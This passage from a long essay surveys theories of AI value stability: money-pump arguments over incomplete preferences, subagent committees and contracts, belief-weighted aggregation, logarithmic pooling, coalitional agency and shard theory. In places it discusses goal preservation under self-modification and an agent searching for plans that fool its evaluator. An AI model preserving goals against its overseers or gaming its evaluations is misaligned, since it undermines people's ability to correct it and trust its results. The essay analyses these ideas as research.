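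The rule does require the agent to remember what it has turned down. One commenter on Thornley's post argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences and such a memory would come to look, from the outside, like one with complete preferences. But the rule excludes only options that are worse than a refused one. After choosing the album over the egg, the collector may still swap the album for the egg tomorrow, and will refuse only if the egg comes with a dollar less. Bales, who defines preferences by behaviour, suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to model what AIs do, though he doesn't argue for this at length.

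### Replies from Yudkowsky and Habryka

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that the missing axioms were easy to supply. An agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. If an agent has a preferential gap between two goods, Yudkowsky would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete such a cycle, and the agent would have no grounds to object. He argued that combining this with the complete class theorem gives a coherence theorem.

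Thornley answered that the first pump rules out only cycles, which is weaker than requiring transitivity, and that his rule does give the agent a reason to object to the swaps. Yudkowsky then asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, doesn't fit expected utility theory, and still avoids dominated strategies. Otherwise, he said, one might as well point to a rock, which can't be dominated because it has no preferences. Thornley thought this comparison was backwards, because a rock can be described as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete.

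Another commenter suggested a trader who prefers one basket of fruit to another only if it has at least as many apples and at least as many bananas, and more of one of them. Say she starts with five of each and trades one apple for two bananas, leaving her with four apples and seven bananas. Someone then offers her one apple for three bananas, which would leave her with five apples and four bananas. She has no preference between that basket and the one she holds, but that basket is worse than the one she started with, so under Thornley's rule she refuses.

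Her behaviour is consistent and undominated, and it fits a utility function in which an apple is worth one and a half bananas. If no chance is involved and she ends up with a basket that no available basket beats, we can always fill in the gaps in her preferences so that her basket ranks first. Yudkowsky can therefore say that we can view any single series of trades as maximising utility. But tomorrow she might make trades that imply a different exchange rate, which today's utility function won't predict. Fitting a new function each day does little to explain what carries her values over time.

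Yudkowsky had asked for something powerful, however, and the trader isn't. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that the post "does actually seem wrong" and that its critique of completeness needed to be more compelling. He found completeness quite reasonable, and he also asked for a realistic case of a highly intelligent and economically useful system without it. Thornley said he was working on one.

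Habryka also objected to the title, because the theorems Thornley discusses are real and relevant to coherence. He said one could just as well claim that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because people dispute the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. This disagreement is mostly about the term "coherence theorem". Thornley uses it for a theorem showing that agents who avoid dominated strategies must maximise expected utility, without further assumptions about preferences, and nobody in the exchange produced one. Habryka's other objection is stronger, because Thornley and Petersen showed that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid dominated strategies, but not that anyone is likely to build a capable agent of this kind.

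### Reasons to become coherent

Even an agent that does lose money might not respond by acquiring a utility function. The diner paid her penny in the course of a series of improvements, each of which she wanted. Katja Grace, who writes about the future of AI, asked why the diner should respond by changing her taste in pizza rather than by no longer minding the loss of the penny.

Grace's second example makes the puzzle worse. Someone considers an apple worth one dollar and also worth two. She will swap two apples for two dollars, and then two dollars for one apple. She will also swap one apple for two dollars, and then two dollars for two apples. Since she accepts trades in both directions, she seems committed to valuing one apple and two apples equally. If her other preferences connect to apples and money, she may end up valuing everything equally. Grace says this person could then justify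 becoming less coherent just as easily as becoming more coherent.

A commenter replied that people don't compare only neighbouring steps. After one trip round the circle, the diner can see that she has the same pizza she started with and a penny less, which none of her tastes in pizza favours. She can learn to notice when her preferences are working against each other, and stop. This seems right, but while it gives her a reason to avoid the loop, it doesn't show which of the three preferences she should give up.

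Bales shows that giving up a preference to escape a cycle also has a disadvantage. Suppose an AI that prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$, and $C$ to $A$ is designing a successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to leave out one of its own, for example by making the successor prefer $A$ to $C$. The successor will then spend resources to get $A$ instead of $C$. The original AI prefers $C$, so it considers this worse than wasting them. The argument for goal preservation uses the same reasoning, but here it gives an agent without a utility function a reason not to create a successor with one.

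Outside pressure might push an agent toward coherence even if it has no internal reason to become coherent. The forum post *Agency and Coherence* argues that an incoherent agent surrounded by inanimate matter falls into traps only by chance, whereas coherent agents will actively look for ways to exploit it. Incoherence can also be wasteful when no one exploits it. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it cuts everything outside its main business. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) accordingly treats coherence as a force acting on agents.

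Bales gives evidence that the pressure on agents to satisfy the axioms may be weak. Company boards usually vote by majority, which can produce cycles even if every member is consistent. On a board of three, Alice and Bob might prefer $X$ to $Y$, Bob and Carol $Y$ to $Z$, and Carol and Alice $Z$ to $X$. Companies still vote this way despite ruthless competition. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because a richer picture of the world leaves more room for inconsistency.

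To exploit an agent's inconsistent preferences, someone must know about them and be able to offer the right trades. A fraudster would usually find it easier to lie, and consistent preferences don't protect against that. Making an AI satisfy every axiom also takes computing power and effort that could go into, for example, a better understanding of finance. Bales concludes that advanced AI probably won't fully satisfy the axioms, though the pressure to avoid exploitation may push it closer, especially in situations it meets often.

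That push may be even weaker for an agent with gaps in its preferences. If the collector rewrote herself to value eggs slightly above albums, she would no longer need to remember what she had turned down, but she would also end up with more eggs and fewer albums. The benefit of not having to remember is so small that it needn't decide whether she wants that change, just as an extra dollar doesn't decide her choice between the egg and the album.

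## Values held by a committee of subagents

An agent doesn't have to lose anything by having preferential gaps. Such gaps are easy to understand if the agent consists of several parts that want different things, as when a runner sets her alarm for six and then wants to stay in bed. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the mind as a crowd of simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself. Kaj Sotala, who had argued against applying utility functions to people, later drew on neuroscience and psychotherapy in a series of LessWrong posts on how a brain could develop competing parts.

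The psychiatrist George Ainslie attributed the runner's trouble to the way people discount future rewards. In a simple version of his theory, a reward's present value is its size divided by one plus the delay in hours. Suppose the lie-in is worth 50 at six o'clock, and the run is worth 100 but brings its reward only at nine. At nine the evening before, the lie-in is worth 50/10 = 5 and the run 100/13, or about 7.7, so she sets the alarm. At six the lie-in is worth 50 and the run only 100/4 = 25. Ainslie thought that the interests behind these competing choices bargain with each other over time. The runner may get up after all if she sees today's choice as a precedent for other mornings.

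### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Wentworth gave this idea a mathematical basis in *Why Subagents?* (2019). His example is an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. It has a preferential gap between pepperoni and mushroom, so it keeps whichever it already has when offered the other. Its preferences contain no cycle, so the diner's money pump doesn't work on it.

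We can put the pizzas in order so that the agent never prefers an earlier one to a later one. There are two ways to do it:

- cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both
- cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both

If we number the pizzas from 0 to 3 along either line, the agent chooses the higher number whenever it has a preference. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. Its drawback is that it suggests a hidden preference between pepperoni and mushroom, when the agent wants to keep whichever one it has.

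He suggests thinking of the agent as a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. One member uses the first line as its utility function, and another uses the second. A swap from cheese to pepperoni takes the first member from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so both approve. A swap from pepperoni to mushroom takes the first member from 2 to 1, so it objects. The second member objects to the reverse swap.

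This works for any preferences without cycles, as long as there are finitely many options. If the agent prefers $Y$ to $X$, every such line puts $Y$ later. If it has no preference, some lines put $X$ later and others put $Y$ later. A committee with one member for each line therefore accepts exactly the swaps the agent would.

Usually a much smaller committee is enough. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members that will do the order dimension of the preferences. The order dimension is two for the four pizzas above. With three toppings there are eight possible pizzas, and an agent that always wants more toppings but won't give one up for another needs a committee of three.

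The committee can also represent an agent whose preferences depend on its history. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. To describe this consistently, we have to count "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states. The traveller can't move directly from one to the other, so she has no preference between them. The committee handles this missing preference as before.

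His main example of such a system is a financial market. Traders who have grown rich have more influence on the market's overall holdings. The market might hold mostly bonds if cautious traders have done well, and mostly shares if bold ones have. The traders won't give their wealth away to restore an earlier distribution, so the market has no preference between the two portfolios. Economists say that the market has no representative agent, meaning that no single utility maximiser would make the same choices, yet markets are famously hard to exploit.

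Wentworth guessed that people also consist of several optimisers negotiating with each other. He would bet on a future AI finding these, rather than a single optimiser, if it worked out someone's values from a complete brain scan. His theorem doesn't show this. People can have gaps in their preferences because they lack information or time to think, and the committee would then exist only in an observer's description, like the utility function of the robot that always turns left. The theorem also doesn't cover uncertainty. Wentworth conjectured that a similar result holds for gambles but hadn't tried to prove it.

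A reader asked why the parts of a brain would all need to agree when a majority might be enough. Another replied that they don't literally all need to agree, but that some parts can block certain decisions, and that the other parts hardly matter for those decisions.

If the runner does contain a committee like this, the part of her that wants to sleep can veto the pill that would end her wish to stay in bed. But such vetoes don't guarantee that a committee carries values as stably as a single utility function does. They don't protect against a change that all the members want, and the members may all want to give up their vetoes.

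### The contract

Wentworth changed his mind after an argument with Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell cast themselves as two subagents who have to share a pizza, with these utilities:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Someone occasionally offers to replace John and David's pizza with another, and either of them can refuse. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

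Suppose that half the time they hold mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and the other half they hold anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. If both use their vetoes, they keep what they have, and John averages 1.5 and David 2. If both agree in advance to waive these vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. John then averages 2 and David 2.5, so both gain from the agreement.

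The deal is less attractive to David if people offer pepperoni more often. Suppose they hold mushroom only a quarter of the time, and anchovy the other three quarters. David would then lose by waiving his veto every time, but a lottery solves the problem:

| Agreement | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Both waive them | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| John waives his, and David waives his with a chance of 1/3 | 1.5 | 2.75 |

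Under the last agreement, they eat anchovy three quarters of the time, as they did with vetoes. The other quarter of their pizzas are pepperoni instead of mushroom, and each of them gains 0.25.

In Wentworth and Lorell's version, the two subagents draw the lottery once, when they sign their agreement. If David has to waive his veto, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so it has a utility function. If he keeps his veto, the pair ranks both pepperoni and anchovy above mushroom but won't swap either for the other. A utility function that gives pepperoni and anchovy the same value also fits these preferences.

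The general argument concerns what Wentworth and Lorell call strong incompleteness. An agent's preferences are strongly incomplete if, for some three options $A$, $B$ and $C$, it prefers $B$ to $A$ but has no preference between $C$ and either of them. One example is mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy. Another is the literacy policy, the same policy plus a dollar, and the policy that helps people reach sixty.

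Such an agent can add a preference for $C$ over $A$ with some probability, which makes it get $C$ more often, and a preference for $B$ over $C$ with another probability, which makes it get $C$ less often. If it chooses these probabilities so that the two effects cancel, the only overall change is that it sometimes gets $B$ instead of $A$.

If no such triple exists, the preferences already fit a utility function. We can put options in the same class when the agent has no preference between them. Suppose it prefers $B$ to $A$, and $A'$ is in the same class as $A$. It must have a preference between $B$ and $A'$, since otherwise $A$, $B$ and $A'$ would form such a triple. It can't prefer $A'$ to $B$, because it would then prefer $A'$ to $A$. So it prefers $B$ to everything in $A$'s class, and we can rank the classes and number them. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subagents have a reason to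 keep making contracts until they become a single utility maximiser.

They present this as a sketch and list several problems. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract, but when they trade, they consider only whether the new pizza is better than the old one. If vegetarians were offering sausage pizza for mushroom, the two should sometimes accept mushroom just to trade it away. The value of mushroom would then depend on how many vegetarians they still expected to meet, so the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking. They might also disagree about which offers are likely, and then there may be no lottery that suits both. Finally, the bargaining might break down.

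### Does the committee need a contract?

Thornley objected that the argument covers only one way to make decisions with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. The fuller form of his own rule also looks ahead. The agent rules out a series of trades if another available series is at least as good by every member's utility function and better by at least one, then chooses freely among the rest. Suppose John and David hold mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then swap that for pepperoni. Keeping mushroom gives them utilities of 2 and 1, while ending with pepperoni gives them 3 and 2. The rule therefore excludes keeping mushroom, without any change to the committee's preferences.

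A short-sighted committee could still miss out on the pepperoni, but it wouldn't know what it had missed, so it would have no reason to reform itself. Thornley concluded that the argument applies when someone far-sighted sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell had already allowed for this case, where a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences.

Even a far-sighted designer can't always help a short-sighted agent. Suppose the agent must choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Half the time, taking the album would later let it trade up to the egg plus a dollar, and the other half, taking the egg would later let it trade up to the album plus a dollar. Making the agent always take the egg, or always take the album, leaves its chance of missing a better deal at one half.

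Wentworth answered that agents can look ahead and still not know what trades will come up. Someone who trades mushroom for anchovy may never get the chance to trade the anchovy for pepperoni. Thornley replied that the agent can treat the first trade as a gamble and may have a preferential gap between that gamble and the mushroom pizza, in which case neither choice is a mistake.

Another commenter thought the agent should still take the gamble, since in each case the result is either better than mushroom or not comparable with it. But this principle leads to a cycle. It tells the collector to prefer

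1. the album to a coin flip between the album less a dollar and the egg plus a dollar,
2. that coin flip to the egg,
3. the egg to a coin flip between the egg less a dollar and the album plus a dollar, and
4. that second coin flip to the album.

Thornley seems right that an agent with incomplete preferences can reject the principle. Without the principle, the pressure on the agent to complete its preferences is much weaker.

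His rule suits a single agent with two utility functions better than it suits two subagents with their own plans. The rule lets the committee give up mushroom and stop at anchovy, which John likes less. If the chance of going on to pepperoni is $r$, John expects $1+2r$ from the first swap, compared with 2 for keeping the mushroom, so he will agree only if $r$ is at least one half. But once they have the anchovy, David would rather keep it. John will therefore want a promise from David before he gives up the mushroom, and that promise is a contract. So whether the committee needs a contract depends partly on whether its members are real or only a way of describing the agent's choices.

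Another commenter pointed out that real subagents might also have preferences about the bargaining process itself, such as disliking the effort of negotiating or the use of a lottery. In the lottery example, each side gains only 0.25, so David won't sign if he minds leaving his dinner to chance by more than that. A committee like this could keep its vetoes indefinitely without any member making a mistake.

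### Adding up the members' utilities

The contract resembles a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

John and David's lottery fits this pattern. If David's utility counts twice as much as John's, the weighted sum is 4 for mushroom and 7 for both pepperoni and anchovy. A maximiser of this sum always swaps mushroom for anchovy and is indifferent to then swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so it can let a lottery decide. With equal weights, the sums are 3 for mushroom, 4 for anchovy and 5 for pepperoni, which gives the same ranking as when both waive their vetoes.

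More generally, a joint policy is efficient if no other policy would make one member better off without making another worse off. If the members can also use lotteries, every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and giving one member all the weight is efficient too. Nor does it imply that a committee will be efficient. But if the members have the same beliefs and can make binding agreements, they can usually do at least as well by becoming one utility maximiser.

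### Members who disagree about the facts

The weighted sum stops working when the members have different beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed this with the example of a robot that has to divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

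If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. They could instead bet on the cake's color by telling the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each expects to win this bet, so each expects to get $0.9\times30=27$.

No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's share of the weight is below one third, the robot gives Bob everything, whatever the colour. If it's between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake, and if it's above two thirds, the robot gives Alice everything. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these options tie, and the robot could let the colour decide between them. Even then, one of the owners would expect at most 20.

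To find out what the robot should do, start from the weighted sum of expected utilities before it sees anything. Write $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the weights, and $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ for the probabilities that Alice and Bob give to an observation $o$. Each owner's expected utility is an average over the possible observations, weighted by that owner's own probabilities. What the robot does after seeing $o$ affects only the terms for $o$, so it should choose the action $a$ that maximises

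$$w_1P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1\mid o,a]+w_2P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2\mid o,a].$$

The robot uses Alice's beliefs to work out what is good for Alice and Bob's to work out what is good for Bob. It also gives more weight to whoever better predicted what it has seen. If they start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the ratio of their weights becomes 9 to 1, and Alice gets the cake. If they had disagreed less, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the ratio would be only 3 to 2, and the robot would split the cake.

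The same rule would apply to subagents in one mind. A hiker might have a cautious part that puts the chance of rain at 0.9 and a carefree part that puts it at 0.3. If they start with equal weights, a wet day makes the ratio of their weights 3 to 1 in favour of the cautious part, because $0.5\times0.9$ is three times $0.5\times0.3$. A second wet day with the same forecasts makes it 9 to 1. A dry first day would have made it 1 to 7. The hiker would seem to become more cautious as it rained, although neither part had changed what it wanted.

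If both parts had given rain the same probability, the weights would have stayed the same, and Harsanyi's fixed sum would have described the hiker. Because their beliefs differ, she trades caution against fun at one rate on Monday and another on Tuesday, so no fixed weighted sum describes her. We could invent a utility function that gives caution more weight after rain, but neither part values rain in itself.

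Critch gives another description, in which an imaginary fact determines both how the world works and which utility function is correct. In the cake example, either Alice is right about the colour and her wishes ought to count, or Bob is right and his ought to. The robot is then an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that is unsure which of these is true. The description is artificial, but Critch suggests that a person who followed the rule might experience the change in weights as discovering the answer to a moral question.

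The rule can be reflectively stable. The robot's later choices are the ones the original plan prescribed, so by its own standard it has no reason to rewrite itself after seeing a red cake. Bob, who now gets nothing, does have a reason to rewrite it. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, say that such contracts could help negotiations if the parties are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled. For a mind made of subagents, the arrangement therefore lasts only if a part that keeps losing its bets can't get out of it.

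Economists disagree about whether such agreements deserve respect. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) describes the problem of "spurious unanimity", in which people agree on a choice only because their different beliefs and different wishes cancel out, as in Alice and Bob's bet. In 1995, Philippe Mongin proved that if people have different beliefs, a group that maximises expected utility can't generally prefer everything that all its members prefer.

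Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that unanimity should bind a group only when its members agree about the relevant probabilities. The group must then use a weighted sum of their utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs. The cake bet no longer has to go ahead, since Alice and Bob disagree about the colour. But agreement about probabilities can be spurious too. In Pivato and Tchouante's example, exactly one of three things is true, and Ann and Bob give them these probabilities:

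| | $r$ | $s$ | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first, both | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Ann, after learning that $t$ is false | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Bob, after learning that $r$ is false | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Both now think $s$ is almost certainly false, and the average of their beliefs also gives it a very low probability. They would bet on "$r$ or $t$" at good odds. But their combined evidence leaves only $s$, so they would certainly lose. Members of a committee therefore need to share their evidence before they vote or bet. Critch's rule assumes they have already done so and still disagree. He admits this is unrealistic when one member knows that the other has seen something it hasn't, and suggests that members might trade influence for information. They would also have to report their beliefs honestly, which his theorem doesn't guarantee.

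### When pooling suits every member

So far, the subagents have had separate beliefs and desires. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) instead describe each subagent with a single probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes. $P_i(o)$ is the probability that the subagent would bring about outcome $o$ if it acted alone. Its utility for $o$ is $\log P_i(o)$, so it prefers the outcomes it is more likely to bring about. They chose log-probability as the utility because neural networks usually learn by maximising the log-probability of their training data.

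To combine subagents into one agent, they multiply the distributions together, raise each to the power of its weight, and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$P(o)=\frac1Z\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}.$$

This is called logarithmic pooling. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

Pooling can't benefit every member when there are only two outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are going for a run and staying in bed, and one member brings about a run 60% of the time and another 80% of the time. Both prefer the run, and the pooled figure lies between 60% and 80%, so the first member gains and the second loses. If instead one favoured the run and the other favoured bed, each would pull the figure away from what the other wanted.

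A third outcome makes it possible for everyone to gain. Suppose two parts of a person both like to spend the evening at home, but one of them would sometimes go to the cinema and the other to a concert:

| | Home | Cinema | Concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Second part | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |
| Ordinary average | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

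The logarithmic pool raises each part's expected utility from about −0.36 to −0.32 (using natural logarithms). Each part gets its least favourite evening more often, but the extra evenings at home more than make up for this. With an ordinary average, both would drop to about −0.45. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make one part better off without making another worse off. Averaging is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen part decide, so each part risks having an evening chosen by the other.

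Some of their other results count against expecting coalitions to be harmonious at every level. A subagent that gains from joining a group may itself contain parts that lose. For example, a person may be better off in a productive team while the part of her that wants to sleep is worse off. Some sets of subagents can't form a group that benefits everyone, whatever weights they use. But if a group does benefit every member, any agent that behaves similarly enough to the group can also be divided into parts that all benefit.

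Lee and colleagues also prove that we can split any agent into as many different subagents as we like, so the existence of a division doesn't show that those subagents carry the agent's values. They accept that the parts in their model need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network. The model also leaves out a common reason for joining forces, which is that a group can achieve things its members can't achieve alone.

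### Coalitions that don't merge

Richard Ngo, one of the three, has tried to develop an account of agents that remain coalitions. He distrusts weighted sums because they can't express fairness between the members. Suppose Alice and Bob have one cake that they can't cut, and their joint utility function values Alice getting it and Bob getting it equally. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin for the cake is exactly as good as giving it to Alice. Many people would say the coin toss is better because it's fair. Ngo follows the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who thinks rational agents may reject independence to keep fair agreements.

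A coalition that values fairness in this way must remember the toss and treat the result as settled, much as Thornley's collector has to remember what she turned down. If Bob loses and the coalition considers only who might get the cake from now on, it will want another toss after every toss.

Commenters replied that Alice and Bob could still merge efficiently by tossing a coin to decide which utility maximiser to become. Ngo answered that this works only under ideal conditions. The loser would want to back out, and both would have a reason to lie about their utilities beforehand to get better terms. He prefers procedures that members have a reason to follow honestly, such as "I cut, you choose" for dividing a cake. For a whole mind, he suggests that subagents might use something like a prediction market to settle beliefs, an auction to choose plans and a vote to decide between values. But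 nobody has shown that subagents would agree to this arrangement, or that they would keep it if they could rewrite themselves.

In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo applies the idea to changes in an agent's values over time. He treats each goal as a subagent that tries to preserve itself, and adds a further goal of making all the others simpler and more systematic. The agent's values develop through bargaining among these goals. If the systematising goal always won, the agent would end up with one simple goal, like the paperclip maximiser. If the older goals have enough bargaining power, they survive in some form. For example, a medieval believer who wants to get to heaven might still want to avoid torture in this life after concluding that there is no heaven.

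In such an agent, even a fairly stupid subagent can keep its influence if it secured a place before the others became clever. Ngo says his childhood goals still affect what he does. He compares this to the American states, which kept some of their rights when they formed a union. This stability differs from the chess robot's because the values can change a great deal as long as the existing subagents get acceptable terms.

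tsvibt (2023), in *The cosmopolitan-Leviathan enthymeme*, discusses a more ambitious family of claims, that a powerful mind would be, or should be, a growing society of agents. In some versions, such a mind is reflectively stable even though it has no fixed goals. The word "enthymeme" means an argument with an unstated premise. In this case, one thing the argument needs is a reason for newly powerful members to go on honouring terms that they could now overturn.

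The mathematics for this is still missing. *Hierarchical Agency* calls for a theory that treats the whole and its parts as the same kind of thing, so that the same theory can apply to a subagent, a person or a company. A system of voting subagents that produces only a contract wouldn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. Ngo also wants such a theory, but describes his own ideas as speculative and vague.

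The hardest problem Ngo raises is what would make agreements between subagents binding. No court can enforce an agreement between a person and her younger self, and her younger self may have been badly mistaken about what she was promising. Updateless agents might keep such promises anyway, but Ngo doubts that the usual reasoning applies, because the younger self wasn't clever enough to predict whether the older one would comply. He suggests that each self has a reason to set a good example. If she breaks the promises she made at twenty, she can hardly expect herself at sixty to keep the ones she makes now. Keeping them may also be easy, since she is probably richer and more capable than she was.

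This is close to Ainslie's explanation of why the runner sometimes gets out of bed. Ngo's mentoring page, *Richard Ngo*, lists a project that studies past, present and future selves as players whose interests only partly agree. But setting a precedent gives the runner a reason to get up today only if she believes that tomorrow's self will follow it. Ngo leaves open whether many kinds of agent would settle on staying loyal to their past selves, and he makes finding out a central aim of his research.

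## Values held as learned heuristics: shard theory

Shard theory starts with learned rules such as "if there is a diamond in front of you, go to it", which are much simpler than a subagent that can bargain and keep promises. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who published the theory in 2022, argued that human values consist of such learned, context-bound influences, which they called shards.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses friendship to show how a shard forms. When someone's friend smiles, a reward signal in the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come up more readily in similar situations. After many such events, the person has a shard that favours spending time with the friend.

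### How reward builds a value

Pope and Turner think people learn most of their values after birth. In an interview by Filan (2023), Pope said that the genome specifies the brain's initial state, which contains little information about behaviour. The brain then learns a model of the world by constantly predicting what its senses will pick up next, and reward strengthens whatever thinking led up to it. Pope believes large neural networks learn in much the same way, mostly by prediction with some training by reward, so he expects the theory to apply to AI systems too.

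The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that human values are partly heritable. This counts against the idea that people start out nearly blank, but genes could also affect values indirectly, by changing what a person finds rewarding.

Imagine a robot whose trainers reward it for reaching diamonds and for looking after dogs. (Pope and Turner's own example is a baby who learns to reach for juice.) According to the theory, it would acquire its values in roughly four stages:

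1. The robot happens to move towards a diamond and gets a reward. Training strengthens the rule "if a diamond is in view, approach it".
2. The robot's world model now keeps track of things it can't see. It turns round, sees a diamond that was behind it, approaches and gets a reward. Training strengthens turning round whenever the world model places a diamond behind the robot.
3. Many rules of this kind link up into crude planning. The robot predicts where an action will lead and is more likely to take it if there is a diamond at the end.
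4. Sometimes there is a dog on one side and a diamond on the other. A robot that kept turning from one to the other would reach neither, so training weakens dithering and favours settling on one plan.

Pope and Turner call the last process bidding, which means only that an active shard makes the robot more likely to choose the kinds of plans that led to reward in the past. The dog-shard has more influence on the choice near a kennel, and the diamond-shard has more near a mine.

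Each shard consists of many smaller rules. Turner imagines that a taste for sweets might contain a few thousand of them, including one that makes a person's mouth water when they hear the word "candy". Someone who lost that rule would still value sweets. Similarly, the robot could lose its rule for looking for diamonds in drawers and still spend most of its time collecting them.

In 2023, Turner and his colleagues looked for shards in a small network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. Turner took this as evidence that real systems develop several values, each active in different situations. But the network couldn't think about its own values or change them, so the experiment provides no evidence about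 whether such values last.

### Why values steer the search

Turner argues that values steer optimisation and are not its target. He worries about what happens if the robot gives every plan a score and picks the highest. Suppose every plan would produce 10 diamonds, but the robot's estimates are off by up to 3 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. The highest estimate will average 11.5 diamonds if the robot compares three plans, and almost 13 if it compares a million.

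This effect is called the optimizer's curse. It does no harm here, because all the plans are equally good. But a wide enough search might find a plan that scores highly but produces no diamonds.

Turner illustrates the alternative with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work, while the other cares about working hard. The child who cares about ratings has a reason to look for ways to fool his mother, and he will find more of them as he gets cleverer. The other child has no such reason, even if his idea of hard work is a bit vague.

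The robot's diamond-shard is supposed to work like the second child's value. It influences which plans the robot thinks of and which it prefers, but the robot isn't trying to make the shard as active as possible. If the robot can think about its own thinking, it will also see that searching for plans that fool its own judgement is a poor way to get diamonds. So it won't look for such plans, just as most people don't try to delude themselves into thinking they are with their friends.

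Pope makes a related distinction between which plans occur to people and how they rank those plans. Someone wondering how to get a person's mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters. He doesn't think of the building exploding and throwing her body clear, although this would also get her out. Human values therefore affect which plans he considers, before he compares any of them.

An agent with a utility function can behave similarly, though. Omohundro's chess robot wouldn't tamper with its win counter either, provided its function valued actual wins. Another researcher, Vivek Hebbar, suggested that an agent could be loyal to an idealised utility function and avoid searching too widely because it knows its own estimates of that function are imperfect. Turner replied that it is "shards all the way down, and all the way up", with no such function behind people's shards.

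A critic pointed out that the robot could go wrong without fooling itself. Suppose its training has left it valuing both diamonds and "liemonds", which resemble diamonds but aren't what its designers wanted. If it fills a warehouse with liemonds, it has made no mistake by its own values. That is a serious problem for the designers, but it isn't evidence that the robot's values are unstable, because the robot would be keeping them.

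### What the shards would rewrite

Turner thinks it makes no literal sense to maximise a shard. A shard produces a tendency to act, and it needn't assign numbers to outcomes or even rank them. So the robot starts out without the kind of utility function Dai had in mind, which leaves open what it does once it can edit itself.

Part of the answer is the familiar argument for goal preservation, since the diamond-shard makes the robot less likely to choose any update that it expects to leave it with fewer diamonds. But this works only if the diamond-shard is active when the robot decides whether to make the update.

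Turner describes a man who is kind nearly everywhere but becomes angry and abusive whenever he is in a certain holiday home with his wife. If he knows this, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the anger. The anger may be overwhelming when he is there, but it doesn't motivate the decisions he makes elsewhere.

Pope told Filan that people endorse some of their tendencies more than others. A programmer who is better at Python than JavaScript would happily take a pill that improved her JavaScript until it was better than her Python, but she would be much less willing to take one that made her a worse person. Pope thinks this difference comes partly from reflection and partly from other people telling us what sort of preferences they want us to have.

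In 2024, Dai asked Turner whether an agent made of shards would eventually become something like an expected-utility maximiser. This might happen if the shards agreed on a compromise or if some of them took over. Turner answered that a wide range of such minds would become maximisers, but he considered this a fairly mild claim.

He explained it with an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog-shard sometimes makes it daydream about dogs while it is working, so it gets less done and ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds than it could have had. By the standards of both shards, it would do better to stop daydreaming. Given enough time and the ability to modify itself, it will look for a way of making decisions in which its values don't interfere with each other.

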